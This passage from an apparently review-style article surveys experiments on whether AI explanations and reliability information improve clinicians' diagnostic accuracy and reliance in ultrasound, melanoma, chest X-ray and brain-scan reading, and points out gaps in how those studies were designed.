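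(revised estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

The weight measures how far a sonographer moves toward the model's estimate. A sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and changes to 213 has moved 13 of the 20 days, which is a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 with predictions alone. It rose to 0.71 with explanations, but the increase was not significant. Trust and time per image did not change significantly either.

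Participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor prior opinion of AI predicted who would improve.

The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done best by copying it. In a task like this, any explanation that persuades people to follow the network will reduce their errors, even if the explanation is nonsense. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also counted how often people relied on the network when it was closer to the truth than they were and ignored it when it was not. People did so 65.8% of the time with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference.

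*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Its model names the features of a skin lesion that dermatologists look for and marks where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with both the prediction and the explanation (p = 0.013).

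One more correct answer out of 16 adds about six points, so the average gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, always with the plain prediction first, so seeing the images a second time could explain some or all of the gain. Barnett's group avoided this problem by varying the order.

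An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

Post-hoc heatmaps have shown a similar pattern to the prototypes in ultrasound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. Only the first increase was significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

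### Individual and general explanations compared

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, conducted in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Some saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant.

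Physicians also accepted the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not it was correct. The boxes may therefore have worked by making physicians check less. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment compares ways of presenting advice and does not test whether explanations are faithful to a model. The typical X-ray, which the experiment treated as a global explanation, is a single example and does not show a model's general rule. A physician could not learn from it how the tool handles older patients or patients with a chest drain.

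*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) also studied local and global explanations in a simulated diagnosis, but measured satisfaction and trust. Approval is a poor substitute for accuracy, since the radiologists preferred the less precise heatmaps. Nobody seems to have compared the decisions of clinicians shown an additive model's curves with those of clinicians shown SHAP charts of the same predictions, or to have compared a concept bottleneck with a heatmap of the same network.

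### Telling clinicians how reliable the model is

Those who favour validation would give doctors evidence of the model's performance instead of an explanation. The form of that evidence appears to matter. In an experiment described in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Describing its performance on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not.

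A message of this kind might read, "The model was right for 24 of the last 40 patients like this one." Participants who saw such information made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. The result supports Ghassemi's suggestion to tell doctors when a model is likely to fail, and counts against publishing only a validation score. However, a patient with a rare combination of diseases may not resemble any earlier patients.

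General warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The diseases, samples and AI were fictitious so that participants could not draw on medical knowledge. Doctors can draw on it in practice, so they might respond differently.

### What these experiments leave open

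Experiments like these can measure accuracy, reliance and time if the AI is sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, so any increase in agreement with the AI would look like an improvement. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations and found that explanations that were themselves correct led people to agree with incorrect predictions.

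None of these designs can show whether patients do better. A more accurate reading does not change the care of a woman whose doctor would have ordered a biopsy anyway. The doctors in the skin study each saw 12 cases, working from a photograph with no medical history or examination. Over several months in a clinic, they might learn where a model fails or stop reading its explanations.

The four views make different predictions about clinicians, and most of those predictions remain untested:

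| View | What it predicts | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Build the explanation in | Clinicians catch more errors than with a post-hoc explanation of the same prediction | Comparisons with unexplained predictions only: no clear effect in ultrasound, a small gain in dermatology |
| Make explanations of opaque networks general | Clinicians who know the model's rule recognise the patients it does not suit | General warnings about error, with fictitious diseases |
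| Keep explanations specific to the patient | A patient's own explanation helps more than one borrowed from another patient with the same diagnosis | Boxes against typical X-rays, both prepared by hand |
| Rely on validation | Clinicians do as well with evidence of reliability as with an explanation | Wang's experiment, which compared ways of reporting performance |

Jabbour and colleagues' design could test the first three with a few more groups. One group would see the biased model's general rule before starting, another would use a readable model with the same bias, and a third would get heatmaps swapped between patients with the same diagnosis.

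Researchers have given even less attention to the demand that explanations stay the same when a model is retrained. The demand makes sense only if clinicians are worse off when a software update changes the reasons given for a prediction but not the prediction itself. Researchers could show clinicians the same cases before and after an update and see whether their decisions change, but nobody seems to have done so.
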